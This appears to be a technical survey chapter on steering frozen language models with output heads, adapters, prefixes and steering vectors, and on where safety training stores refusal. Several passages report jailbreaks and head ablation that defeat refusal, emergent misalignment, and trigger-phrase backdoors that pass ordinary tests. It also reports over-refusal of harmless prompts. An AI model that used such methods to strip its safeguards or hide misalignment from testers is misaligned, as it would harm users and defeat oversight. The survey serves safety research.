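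The scorer can steer the model in two ways. Tokenwise control adjusts every next-token probability. Blockwise control samples several continuations of, say, 32 tokens from the frozen model, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats. In tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, tokenwise control improved little on the baselines, while blockwise control improved on them substantially. Neither matched the simpler method of generating many whole replies and keeping the best. Inaccurate scores may explain part of the shortfall, since the scorers agreed with human preferences on only about 63 percent of test pairs, compared with 71 percent for the reward model used to train them.

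The same scorer also worked without retraining on larger PaLM 2 models, where blockwise control performed about as well as choosing among whole replies. This suggests that the scorer had learned something about text and reward that was not specific to one network's states. A linear head cannot be moved between models like this, because its weights apply only to the coordinates of one model's state.

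Zhou and colleagues estimated the soft value with a separate 1-billion-parameter model and used it to guide frozen Llama models on mathematics. On the MATH benchmark, this guidance raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.9 to 46.7 percent, compared with 45.3 percent for controlled decoding. The guided model also stayed closer to the frozen model, with a divergence of 8.7, compared with 26.8 for controlled decoding. Guidance from the small model also raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter version from 60.6 to 63.1 percent.

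In one test, value guides corrected a fault that training the model's own weights did not. The task was to find a path through a star-shaped graph, and pretraining had taught the model to pick the first step at random. Two methods that update the weights left this fault in place, and a third reduced accuracy to zero. Both kinds of value guide raised accuracy to close to 100 percent.

Zhou and colleagues prove that their method converges to the target given enough data, if some setting of the guide represents the true distribution of future rewards. A large separate network may nearly meet this condition, but it is a strong assumption for a linear head, as the two-word example shows. Their experiments also suggest that scoring every possible next token from one state, as a linear head does, lowers accuracy. A guide that read each candidate token before scoring it was about 1 percentage point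 more accurate than one that scored them all together.

### The softmax bottleneck

The size of the state limits the logits that any linear head can produce across many contexts. Suppose the state has D entries, the vocabulary has V tokens, and the rows of a matrix H are the states of C contexts. A head with weight matrix U produces the logit matrix HUᵀ, with one row per context and one column per token. The rank of this matrix is at most D, however large V is, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck. Retraining U or adding logits that are linear in the state changes the matrix but cannot raise the limit.

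A linear head on a frozen model cannot always adjust a token's logit independently across contexts, even when they call for different treatment. If three states satisfy h₃ = h₁ + h₂, their logits satisfy the same equation under every linear head. A head that raises a refusal token's logit by 5 in the first two contexts must therefore raise it by 10 in the third, even if the first two requests are harmful and the third is harmless. When the states have D = 4,096 dimensions, any 4,097 of them satisfy at least one linear relation, although most such relations have no practical importance.

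The bottleneck is less severe when the rest of the network can adapt. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, show that two dimensions are enough to match the most likely token's correct probability as closely as desired, for a vocabulary of any size. If the tokens' vectors are arranged around a circle, a long state vector that points at one of them gives that token a probability near 1. Representing several equally likely tokens takes more dimensions. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) proved in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that a state needs at least 2k dimensions to cover every uniform distribution over k tokens. A state with 4,096 entries can therefore cover up to 2,048 equally likely tokens.

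Both results let the network adjust its states to suit the head, but a frozen model's states stay where pretraining put them. Zucchet and colleagues also analyzed a head on fixed random states. The number of contexts whose distributions it can store grows with the number of weights in the head and shrinks in proportion to k. By this measure, a stock refusal takes less of the head's capacity than helpful text, because a refusal has one correct next token at each step and helpful text often has many. A head that corrects the original logits has an advantage over one trained from scratch, because it doesn't have to learn the helpful text again.

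*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) suggests that the bottleneck could also explain part of why a model's ordinary next-token probabilities differ from those in real text.

Godey and Artzi found that the bottleneck also hinders training. The error signal loses 95 to 99 percent of its norm when it passes back through U to the layers below. This slows the training of a whole model but does not affect a head trained alone, because the signal reaches the head's weights before any of it is lost.

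### Editing the unembedding

HeadEdit is a direct test of how much a change to the linear readout can improve a model that has already had alignment training. He and colleagues ran each frozen model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one desirable and one undesirable, and recorded the difference between the two final states. They then found the few directions along which these differences varied most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix V, the edited model computes its logits as

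U(I − αVVᵀ)h

The number α, chosen on separate validation data, sets how strongly the edit shrinks or reverses the state's component along those directions. The edit applies only at selected points in a reply and needs no gradient training.

They tested three decisions that aligned models often get wrong: whether to use a tool, whether to refuse a request, and whether to stick to a correct fact when the user disputes it. Each table cell gives accuracy before and after the edit. For the first two tasks, the errors include both using a tool or refusing when the model shouldn't and failing to do so when it should.

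| Model | Tool use | Refusal | Keeping to the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0%, 66.1% | 60.6%, 71.6% | 37.8%, 47.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0%, 54.9% | 65.7%, 70.3% | 25.3%, 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.2%, 67.0% | 85.1%, 86.9% | 42.7%, 49.4% |

Accuracy rose in all nine cases, with no systematic loss of general ability. This is good evidence that the final state contains useful information that the original unembedding does not fully use. Linear probes support this too, since they could predict the model's behavior from that state before the reply began. But the remaining errors are far too common for a guarantee. Even in the best refusal result, about one decision in eight was wrong, and all three models gave up or missed the correct fact more than half the time.

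Ordinary preference training seems to work mainly through earlier parts of the network. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) reports an experiment that copied activations from a preference-tuned model into its untuned original, one layer at a time. Copying from the middle layers did the most to reproduce the preferred behavior, while copying from the early and late layers had little effect. The experiment covered only one pair of models, and its evidence about where training made changes does not rule out achieving a similar effect at the end of the network.

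### Disentangled Safety Adapters

Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, gave the trained part more capacity than a single matrix. Despite the name, these adapters leave the base model's activations unchanged, so they act as output heads. The base model was Zephyr-7B, which follows instructions but has had no explicit safety training. The adapter reads the base model's internal states and produces its own logits z′, which the system mixes with the base model's logits z:

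softmax(λz + (1 − λ)z′)

An operator can change λ at any time without retraining. At λ = 1 the system is the original model, and at λ = 0 only the adapter's logits are used.

One design, a side network, is a much smaller transformer that runs alongside the base model and takes its states at every layer as input. It adds less than 1 percent to the computation. Another design duplicates the base model's last two layers and trains only the copies, which adds about 6 percent. The copies initially behave the same as the originals, so the adapter's text starts out as good as the base model's. For comparison, Krishna and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter inside Zephyr. All the versions were trained on the same human preference data.

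LoRA reduced the StrongREJECT harmfulness score by 93 percent and kept 90 percent of the base model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test. The duplicated layers reduced harmfulness by 86 percent and kept 92 percent of the MT-Bench score. The improved side network reduced harmfulness by only 45 percent at a similar MT-Bench score. An earlier side network had a low StrongREJECT score partly because its answers were poor, a milder version of how a model can be safe by refusing everything.

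Krishna and colleagues then added a gate, a classifier that uses the base model's states to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe. If the prompt is classified as safe, the base model answers without the adapter. Otherwise, the gate turns on the adapter.

| System | MT-Bench (higher is better) | MMLU, general knowledge (higher is better) | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | JailbreakBench (higher is safer) |
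|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, unchanged | 7.07 | 51.2 | 0.58 | 15 |
| LoRA inside Zephyr | 6.37 | 46.0 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Duplicated last layers with gate | 7.07 | 50.2 | 0.11 | 55 |
| Side network with gate | 6.89 | 48.7 | 0.04 | 74 |

The gated side network was at least as safe as LoRA on both tests and kept more of the base model's ability. This is the best evidence so far that a system can become much safer while the original network stays frozen. But the comparison favors the side network because the LoRA model had no gate. Without a gate, the side network's duplicated layers and LoRA made similar tradeoffs, so most of the advantage in ability probably comes from leaving safe prompts to the base model.

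The gate also creates a new way to fail, because Zephyr answers with no protection when the gate misses a harmful prompt. For the duplicated layers, adding the gate raised the StrongREJECT score from about 0.08 to 0.11. If the missed prompts were typical, a miss rate of about 6 percent would account for this increase. Someone who searches for prompts that the gate misses could find many more.

Both successful designs use more than a linear readout of the final state. The side network reads every layer, and the duplicated layers process the states of earlier tokens again. The extra capacity also helps with some classification tasks. When Krishna and colleagues trained classifiers on Mistral 7B to detect errors in summaries, a linear readout had an AUC of 0.62 and a side network had 0.90. On hate speech, the linear readout had 0.96 and the side network 0.98.

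Other safety heads are also nonlinear but small compared with the frozen model. *HyperSafe* (2026) sends harmful prompts to a refusal using a side network with 3 to 4 percent as many weights as the base model. On a 70-billion-parameter model, *SafeSpec* (2026) scores safety with a two-layer network of about 33 million weights, less than 0.05 percent of the model's size.

### Errors over a long reply

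A small chance of failure at each token becomes a large one over a long reply. If each token has an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tokens is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Over 10,000 tokens, the risk is 63 percent. To keep it below 1 in 1,000 for a 1,000-token reply, the rate per token has to be about one in a million.

Failures are not independent in practice, but the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tokens still cannot exceed 10 percent, the sum of the individual chances. That limit applies only if the rate of 1 in 10,000 holds on text the system itself writes. Developers often measure error rates on recorded text, where every earlier token is correct. When the system runs on its own output, one error can make later errors more likely, just as a reservoir's readout can fit its training data exactly and still fail in closed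 loop.

Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions, gives a bound on how much errors can compound. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in the situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is at most 1. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that over T steps the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. For a 1,000-token reply with ε = 1/10,000, this would mean about 48 wrong tokens on average, compared with 0.1 if errors did not spread.

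*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reduces this growth by training on the situations the learner itself reaches. In its method, DAgger, the current learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each step, and the learner is retrained on these answers together with the earlier data. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over afterward, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches. Zhou and colleagues train their guide in a similar way, collecting new text with the current guide in control. A second round raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

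The benefit depends on whether recovery is possible, which u measures. Ordinary safety training often leaves a model with little ability to recover, since it may seldom refuse once a harmful reply has started, as Zhang and colleagues found. A head trained only on the first few tokens of replies would have the same weakness. DAgger can supply the missing examples, but it cannot reduce ε below the error of the best available head on those states.

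For linear heads on frozen features, how errors grow with reply length also depends on whether the head can represent the target. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this kind of model in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and measure error as the distance between the model's and the target's distributions over whole replies. When quality is scored from 0 to 1, this distance limits how much their average quality can differ. If some setting of the head matches the target exactly, ordinary next-token training finds a good approximation efficiently, and the guarantee does not get worse as replies get longer.

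If no setting of the head matches the target, the guarantee can weaken as replies get longer. Suppose the best head is within a distance of 0.01 of the target for replies of 1,000 tokens. Next-token training may select a head whose squared distance is larger by a factor proportional to length, which is 1,000 here if we ignore constants. The distance would then be about 0.3, and the bound on the loss of quality would rise from 1 percentage point to about 30. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid this growth in the worst case. Another kind of estimator can avoid it in principle, but they also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can entirely remove the dependence on length for these linear models.

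## Adapters and steering vectors inside a frozen network

An output head receives only the network's final state, so it can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded. A change made earlier in the network can keep that information, and the later frozen layers then process the altered activations.

In the exclusive-or example, no readout could recover x₁ from the sum x₁ + x₂. If a frozen layer computes that sum, its weight row is (1, 1). Adding (0, −1) changes the row to (1, 0), so the layer outputs x₁.

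A simple change made at an earlier layer can also affect different requests differently. Adding a fixed vector v to the final state h changes the logits from Uh to Uh + Uv. The extra term Uv is the same for every request, so it can make refusal more likely for all requests but can't target only the harmful ones. If we add v several layers earlier, the attention and nonlinear units that follow can turn it into a different change for each request.

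### What a low-rank adapter can express

A LoRA adapter replaces a frozen weight matrix M with M + BA. If M is m × n, then B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is the adapter's rank. For an input x, the adapter adds B(Ax) to the layer's output. Ax is a list of r numbers, and B uses them as weights to combine its r columns, so the change is always a combination of the same r directions.

In Llama 3.1 8B, whose states have 4,096 entries, the matrix that computes attention queries is 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, about 0.4 percent as many. A rank-1 adapter has 8,192 weights.

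Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, worked out what adapter rank is enough for an adapted network to match a target network exactly. They began with linear networks, where the frozen network multiplies its input by L square matrices in turn, with product P, and the target multiplies it by a single matrix T. If every layer gets a rank-r adapter, the smallest achievable error is the (rL + 1)-th largest singular value of T − P. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along its main directions.) The L adapters can together correct rL of these directions, so the match is exact once rL reaches the rank of T − P. The result requires certain matrices to be invertible, which random matrices almost always are.

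The result extends to networks whose units output max(0, z). Large biases keep most of them above zero, where they behave linearly, so a group of frozen layers can imitate one layer of the target. If both networks have width D and the frozen one is k times as deep, adapters of rank D/k are enough, even when the frozen weights are random. A 32-layer network of width 4,096 can therefore match a 4-layer network of the same width with rank-512 adapters, which together have about twice as many weights as the target.

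For simplified transformers, adapters with a rank of half the width are enough to match any target of the same size. At that rank, B and A together have as many entries as a square matrix M, so the theorem guarantees no reduction in trainable parameters compared with retraining M. These theorems show that suitable adapters exist, but not that training will find them. At a high enough rank, the frozen weights don't limit which of these targets the adapted network can match, including harmful ones.

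Zeng and Lee contrast this with freezing the first layer of a random network and retraining all the later ones. With probability 1, no choice of later weights can exactly reproduce even a one-layer target. When one of the first layer's D units outputs zero, the later layers receive at most D − 1 numbers about D inputs, so they lose some information. But the theorem rules out only an exact match, and only when the first layer has no more units than inputs. A much wider random layer can still support a close approximation, as the universality theorems for random reservoirs show.

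### Prefixes and soft prompts

Prefix tuning leaves every weight unchanged and trains extra vectors that the network treats as earlier tokens. In Li and Liang's *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), these vectors occupy the first positions at every layer. A soft prompt is simpler, with trained vectors only at the input.

A prefix acts through attention, which gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens before it. Suppose a token gives three others the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a one-vector prefix takes half the attention, these weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and their ratios stay the same. With t as the original output, p as the vector that the prefix contributes and a as the prefix's share of attention, the new output is

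(1 − a)t + ap

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) conclude that a prefix can't change the relative attention among the other tokens in the same layer. It can only move the attention output toward the prefix's value vector. The next layer receives altered inputs, so its attention can change, but in fewer ways than if its weights had changed.

When a one-layer transformer trained to sort ten digits in ascending order was adapted to sort them in descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85 percent accuracy, while a one-vector prefix reached 0 percent. Prefixes did much better at selecting skills the model already had. When a model had learned four tasks and had no indication of which one to perform, a prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task from about 25 percent to at least 90 percent. In a deeper model, a 12-vector prefix also combined two learned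 skills, sorting a list and adding one to each element, with 93 percent accuracy. But prefix-tuning reached only 1 percent on a new task, replacing each element with the number of times it occurs in the list.

A shortage of trained weights did not cause the failure. In a four-layer model, a rank-one LoRA adapter learned the counting task to 92 percent accuracy, while a 12-vector prefix with the same number of weights scored 0. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) offers a related explanation, treating a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data and a prompt as evidence about which task it faces. This account implies that prompting has limits that only changing the weights can overcome.

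*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes part of the diagnosis. In its experiments, prefixes changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably but still performed badly. It points instead to the balance between prefix and input, because a long prefix can take a large share of the attention, while a short one has little effect on a long input. The changed attention patterns don't contradict Petrov and colleagues' result, which concerns relative attention within one layer, but they suggest that this limit isn't the main reason prefixes perform poorly in practice.

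In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that a prefix on a single attention head, whose weights they constructed for this purpose, can approximate any continuous function on a sphere. The prefix works like a lookup table, so the head doesn't need new attention patterns among the other tokens. But the table can be enormous. For a sphere of dimension 8, halving the permitted error multiplies their bound on the prefix length by more than 10^113.

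*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that the weights don't have to be specially constructed. With a suitable soft prompt, a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can almost surely approximate any sufficiently smooth target function. Each prompt vector encodes one example input and the target's value there. Attention then averages these values, giving more weight to examples near the current input. Hsu and Lai compare the frozen transformer to a reservoir that the engineer controls through its input instead of its readout.

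*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves a far better bound on the number of prompt vectors needed, but the bound still grows quickly with the number of input dimensions. For a target whose slope is limited and whose inputs vary in ten dimensions, halving the error bound takes about 64 times as many prompt vectors. The paper also proves that, for one-layer transformers, the number of prompt vectors needed to memorize a dataset can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

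### How well steering vectors work

A steering vector is simpler than either method, because the system adds the same direction to the activations at one layer whatever the input. The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts with pairs of opposite answers to the same prompt, one that shows a behavior and one that doesn't. For N pairs, the vector is

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two answers to prompt i. As the model writes its reply, the system replaces each activation x at the chosen layer with x + αv. A positive α should strengthen the behavior and a negative one should weaken it.

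The average includes every systematic difference between the two sets of answers. If the refusals in the examples are also more formal, adding v will make the text more formal too. The right strength can also vary between prompts. If one needs α = 1 and another needs α = 3, using 3 for both may distort the answer to the first. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists both problems as possible reasons steering often fails. It adds that a constant shift may be too crude an approximation, and that large shifts may produce activations unlike any the later layers normally receive.

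Steering can make text much less relevant and coherent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared it with prompting on five categories of behavior. Steering matched or beat prompting at producing personality traits and misaligned traits, but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge about them. It averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompting, and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting.

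These averages don't show whether a carefully chosen setting would avoid the damage. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this on seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Raj chose the layer by its effect on the behavior, then chose the α with the largest effect among those that kept the loss on three tests of general ability within a set limit. Raj then fixed both choices and tested them on new data.

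A setting passed if the 95 percent confidence interval for the behavioral change lay above zero and the intervals for all three ability tests stayed within the budget.

| Permitted loss of accuracy | Settings that passed on new data |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 37.5% |
| 3 percentage points | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 76.8% |

The behavioral effects carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets of data. Most of the uncertainty was about side effects. Some failures at the strictest budget may be noise, because the margin of error is about 1.1 points if steering changes whether 5 percent of 1,500 answers are right, equally often in each direction. But almost one setting in four failed even at the 5-point budget. Settings that passed could still damage abilities outside the three tests, and their effects carried over unevenly from multiple-choice questions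 to free writing.

A behavioral change also doesn't prove that v represents the behavior it is labeled with, since any large disturbance may alter a model's answers. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines which controls are needed to attribute an effect to a particular direction. Raj compared the vectors with random directions of the same length, directions computed from shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed unrelated outputs by the same amount. The real vectors had substantially larger effects, so they carried information specific to the behaviors.

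### Where safety training puts refusal

If safety training stored refusal mainly in the last layers, retraining only the output layer would be a natural way to repair it. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for where refusal is stored by copying weights from a safety-trained model into the corresponding original model. They distinguished attention weights, which move information between tokens, from the weights of the MLPs, the small feed-forward networks that each layer applies to every token separately.

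In their largest test, the original was a 28-layer DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights. They used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the original answered, and 100 harmless prompts chosen in a similar way to reveal excessive refusal. Because of how the harmless prompts were chosen, the last column doesn't give rates for ordinary requests.

| Weights copied into the original | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
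|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLPs, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| MLPs, layers 8–11 (counting from 0) | 13 | 1 |
| Attention and MLPs, last five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Attention and MLPs, second half | 44 | 7 |

The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 had the largest effect of any four-layer block, although most of the total effect came from combinations of blocks. A search that added one block at a time also selected this block first in all six combinations of model and test set, including those with a Llama model. In the Llama model, copying the last five layers produced no refusals on any of three sets of 30 prompts.

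This is good evidence that ordinary safety training does not store refusal mainly near the output. It is weaker evidence about what a newly trained output layer could do, because the copied late layers had learned to work with activations from their own safety-trained early layers. MLPs in these models also contain several times as many weights as attention, so the comparison between the two needs some caution.

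Removing attention heads gives a different result. Each layer's attention consists of several heads, each of which weights the tokens independently. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed a refusal direction, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. For each harmful prompt, they ranked the heads by how strongly their outputs aligned with this direction, positively or negatively, then switched off the highest-ranked ones.

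Harmful answers became much more common in all four models tested, which came from the Llama and Qwen families. In one example, Llama 3 8B gave detailed instructions for poisoning food after losing 50 of its 1,024 attention heads. The important heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers. These results are compatible with those of Zong and colleagues, because a component can be necessary for refusal without being enough to produce it. For instance, attention might carry the evidence of harm to MLPs that turn it into a refusal, though neither experiment establishes this.

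A last layer trained on such a network would depend on the same few heads. If an attacker's prompt suppresses their signal, the final state may no longer show that the request is harmful. Huang and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) reduced these heads' contributions. They then retrained the models while randomly switching off half the heads on harmful prompts. This changed the network below the output layer so that refusal depended on more heads, and attacks succeeded less often. On Llama 3, the success rates of three of the four attacks fell from between 74 and 100 percent to zero, and the fourth fell from 100 to about 1 percent. One attack still succeeded 21 percent of the time on Qwen2.

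### Training an existing refusal circuit

Pretrained models can refuse some harmful requests even before safety training. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied three pretrained models that refused between 16 and 48 percent of harmful requests in one dataset. It searched for a refusal circuit, a small set of MLP units that could produce refusals with all other MLP units turned off. The search trained on-off masks for the units and left the weights unchanged.

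The refusal circuits contained less than 1 percent of the models' parameters. Each model refused every harmful request in the dataset when only the circuit's MLP units were active, and none when only those units were switched off. The first result doesn't show that a circuit can recognize harm, since a system that refuses everything would also score 100 percent. The second is stronger evidence that refusal depends on these units, because switching off an equal number of random units did much less to make the models harmful. Still, separate searches on the same model found circuits that shared only 26 percent of their units, so refusal isn't confined to one circuit.

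Yu and colleagues then trained LoRA adapters on examples of refusals, but let them change only the weights of the circuit's units. The adapted weights are M + KBA, where K is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit in the circuit and a 0 for every other unit. For comparison, they trained ordinary LoRA adapters and adapters restricted to the same number of random units. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests on HarmBench that the model answered harmfully, then the share of harmless requests on XSTest that it refused.

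| Model | Before | Ordinary LoRA | Random units | Refusal circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.3%, 0.8% | 17.0%, 18.8% | 18.9%, 2.8% | 5.7%, 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.0%, 5.2% | 0.6%, 28.4% | 20.8%, 5.6% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6%, 0.8% | 0.6%, 7.6% | 9.4%, 5.2% | 2.5%, 5.6% |

Choosing the circuit's units instead of random ones lowered the average rate of harmful answers by 7 to 15 percentage points across four training runs per model. Ordinary LoRA prevented more harmful answers on two of the three models, but it also made all three refuse more harmless requests.

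The improvement carried over only partly to the harmful prompts in XSTest. On these, the circuit-trained Llama model still gave harmful answers 62.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.5 percent before training and 50.5 percent after ordinary LoRA. Restricting an update to a refusal circuit can therefore limit side effects but still leave refusal unreliable.

These circuits are moderately encouraging for training only the final layer, because the frozen network already produces a refusal signal that the final layer may only have to strengthen. But that signal is too weak or absent for many harmful requests, and the experiment strengthened it by changing MLPs inside the network.

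### Narrow training with broad effects

A small adapter can also make a model much worse, including on subjects absent from the adapter's training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. They found a weaker version of the effect in an open model trained through a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

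Training on the same insecure code did not have this broad effect when the user in the training examples gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as a computer security class.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers to general questions were then misaligned, while 99 percent remained coherent. A single rank-one adapter with fewer than 20,000 weights was enough to cause broad misalignment in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights.

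With r = 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ, so the adapter adds

(aᵀx)b

to the layer's output. This is a steering vector b whose strength depends on the input. The rank limits the change to one direction but does not limit its size, since multiplying b by ten makes the change ten times as large without adding a weight. The frozen layers that follow can then spread its effect to many kinds of answers. Low rank was no barrier to large effects in reservoirs either, where feeding back one output could make a stable network unstable.

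*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, suggests why narrow training can cause broad misalignment. They misaligned the Qwen model with nine rank-one adapters and computed the direction that separated its misaligned answers from its aligned ones. Removing this direction from the activations also greatly reduced misalignment in models trained with larger adapters and on different data. Different kinds of bad advice therefore seem to push the model in a similar direction. If pretraining had already created that direction, a small adapter would only need to activate it, much as a prefix can select a task the model has already learned.

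Ordinary testing can miss the change. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. These models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present, but seemed aligned without it.

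## What a lightly trained network keeps from before

When an engineer trains only a readout or an adapter, the frozen network keeps everything it learned before. Switching off the trained part brings the original behavior back exactly, and nobody needs an experiment to confirm that. The open question is whether training every weight removes old behavior more thoroughly. If it doesn't, the residue counts against fine-tuning in general and not against readout-only training in particular. (Residues of this kind were there before the training, unlike untrained attractors, which the training creates.)

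### A wrapper around an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, worked with small artificial networks so that they would know which skills pretraining had produced. They define a network as having a capability if a linear readout of at least one layer gives the right answer on every input of the relevant kind. Training only the output layer can never remove a capability in this sense, because it leaves every layer's state unchanged.

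In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a small transformer to count letters in strings, nearly always the letter a. They then fine-tuned all its weights to count b's. In some runs, every training string contained exactly one more b than a, so the network could either learn to count b's or keep counting a's and add 1. The second solution outputs g(f(x)), where f(x) is the old count and g(n) = n + 1. They call g a wrapper.

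The evidence favored the wrapper explanation. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's and made the counting of b's worse. A linear probe could still recover the number of a's from the activations. When retrained on its old task, the network reached perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps, while a control network pretrained to count b's took 4,500. That is only a third fewer steps, and at a higher learning rate the probe recovered the old count less well. When pretraining had included more practice on b's, the old skill came back much faster, within 100 to 1,000 steps.

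The researchers repeated the test on language models that write simple children's stories. Pretraining had taught the models to include plot twists on request, and fine-tuning taught them to leave twists out. The researchers then trained for twists again. The table compares how often twists appeared in one of the fine-tuned models and in a control whose pretraining data had no twists.

| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
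|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then learned to avoid them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two models behaved the same at the start, but one relearned faster. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories. The training loss is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

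### Going around toxic directions

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in a real alignment method, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of texts, raising the probability of the preferred text relative to the other. They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, an early language model with 24 layers, to make its text less toxic.

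Their analysis uses the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum over its units,

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢᵀx)

Here kᵢ determines which states activate unit i, σ is a nonlinear function, and vᵢ is the direction that the unit adds to the state. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that recognized toxic comments with 94 percent accuracy. They then selected the 128 vectors vᵢ closest in direction to the probe. Many of these raise the probability of insults and swear words.

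DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, but every weight matrix and vector, including the toxic ones, still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic units became less active because small changes across earlier layers shifted the state x away from the regions that activate them. Suppose a unit adds max(0, kᵀx)v to the state, and the shift takes kᵀx from 2 to −1. The unit then adds nothing, although k and v are unchanged, and any input that raises kᵀx above zero will make it add a multiple of v again.

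The cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself, because the weights that produce the new behavior moved just as little as the rest. The drop in activity is more informative, but it explains only part of the effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic units to their average activity after DPO and left the other units alone. This reproduced 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from slight shifts in very many units. A little over half of these units moved the state away from the toxic direction, and the others moved it closer. When Yang and colleagues transferred the activity of all the units that moved the state away, they reproduced 85 to 121 percent of DPO's effect.

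DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place, but it does more than switch them off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty in training made the changes small and widespread. The counting network had no such penalty, and its wrapper was confined to a few neurons. Neither training objective rewards deleting what the model no longer uses.

In the same experiments, Yang and colleagues subtracted a suitably scaled version of the probe's direction from the last layer's activations, without changing any weights. This achieved between 50 and 94 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity but made next-word prediction slightly worse. A fixed correction close to the output can therefore do much of what training the whole network did to reduce toxic wording.

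### Safety training in the first few words

Safety training also leaves much of the original model's behavior in place later in a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this by giving a safety-trained model and its original the same harmful answers to read. At each token they computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next one. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterward. (The word "shallow" in this literature refers to position in the reply. Inside the network, refusal depends largely on the middle layers, as the weight-copying experiments showed.)

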